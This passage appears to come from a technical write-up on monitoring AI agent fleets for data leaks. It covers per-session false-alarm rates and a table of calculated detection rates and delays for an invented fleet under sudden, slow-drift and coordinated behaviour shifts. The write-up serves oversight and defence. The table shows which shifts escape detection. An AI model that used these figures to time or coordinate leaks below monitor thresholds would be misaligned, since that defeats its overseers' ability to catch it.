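A monitor with a low false-alarm rate per action can still raise false alarms in most sessions. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a monitor that checks each of an agent's calls for leaks. Its nominal false-alarm rate was 5% per call, but it flagged 59% of episodes at least once. This was below the expected 69% because the flags clustered in the same episodes. An operator that stops an agent after any alert therefore has to set its limit on false alarms per session or per agent-day.

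The table shows what the test should find in the invented fleet for outbound writes alone. The figures are calculations that assume normal distributions, accurately known baselines and roles whose agents have a standard deviation of 1.2. A real test would probably give worse results.

| Comparison | False alarms per 1,000 agent-days | Sudden change: missed, typical delay | Slow drift: missed, typical delay | Coordinated shift: agents missed | Alerts per 1,000 agent-days after harmless update |
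|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own history, limit on single days | 1.4 | 0%, same day | 0%, 31 days | 98% | 159 |
| Own history, CUSUM | 1.1 | 0%, same day | 0%, about 3 weeks | Over 99% | About 200 |
| Last month's fleet threshold | 1.4 | 86% | 98% | Over 99% | 6 |
| Peers in the same role, same day | 1.4 | 0%, same day | 15%, 43 days | 99% | 1.4 |
| Average of all own-history scores | 0.001 | Over 90% | Over 90% | Detects the group the same day, but not which agents | 1 |

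The last column shows how each comparison performs when the monitor doesn't account for the update. The operator should repeat that test after adding the update's measured effect to each agent's expected level. The own-history rows should then return to roughly their ordinary false-alarm rates. If they don't, the update has probably affected some agents more than others.

Each alert level in the table applies to one measure. With 20 measures, the operator has to raise the levels to fit its budget. This will increase delays and misses, so the operator has to run the test again. It should also repeat the test whenever the agents get new tools.
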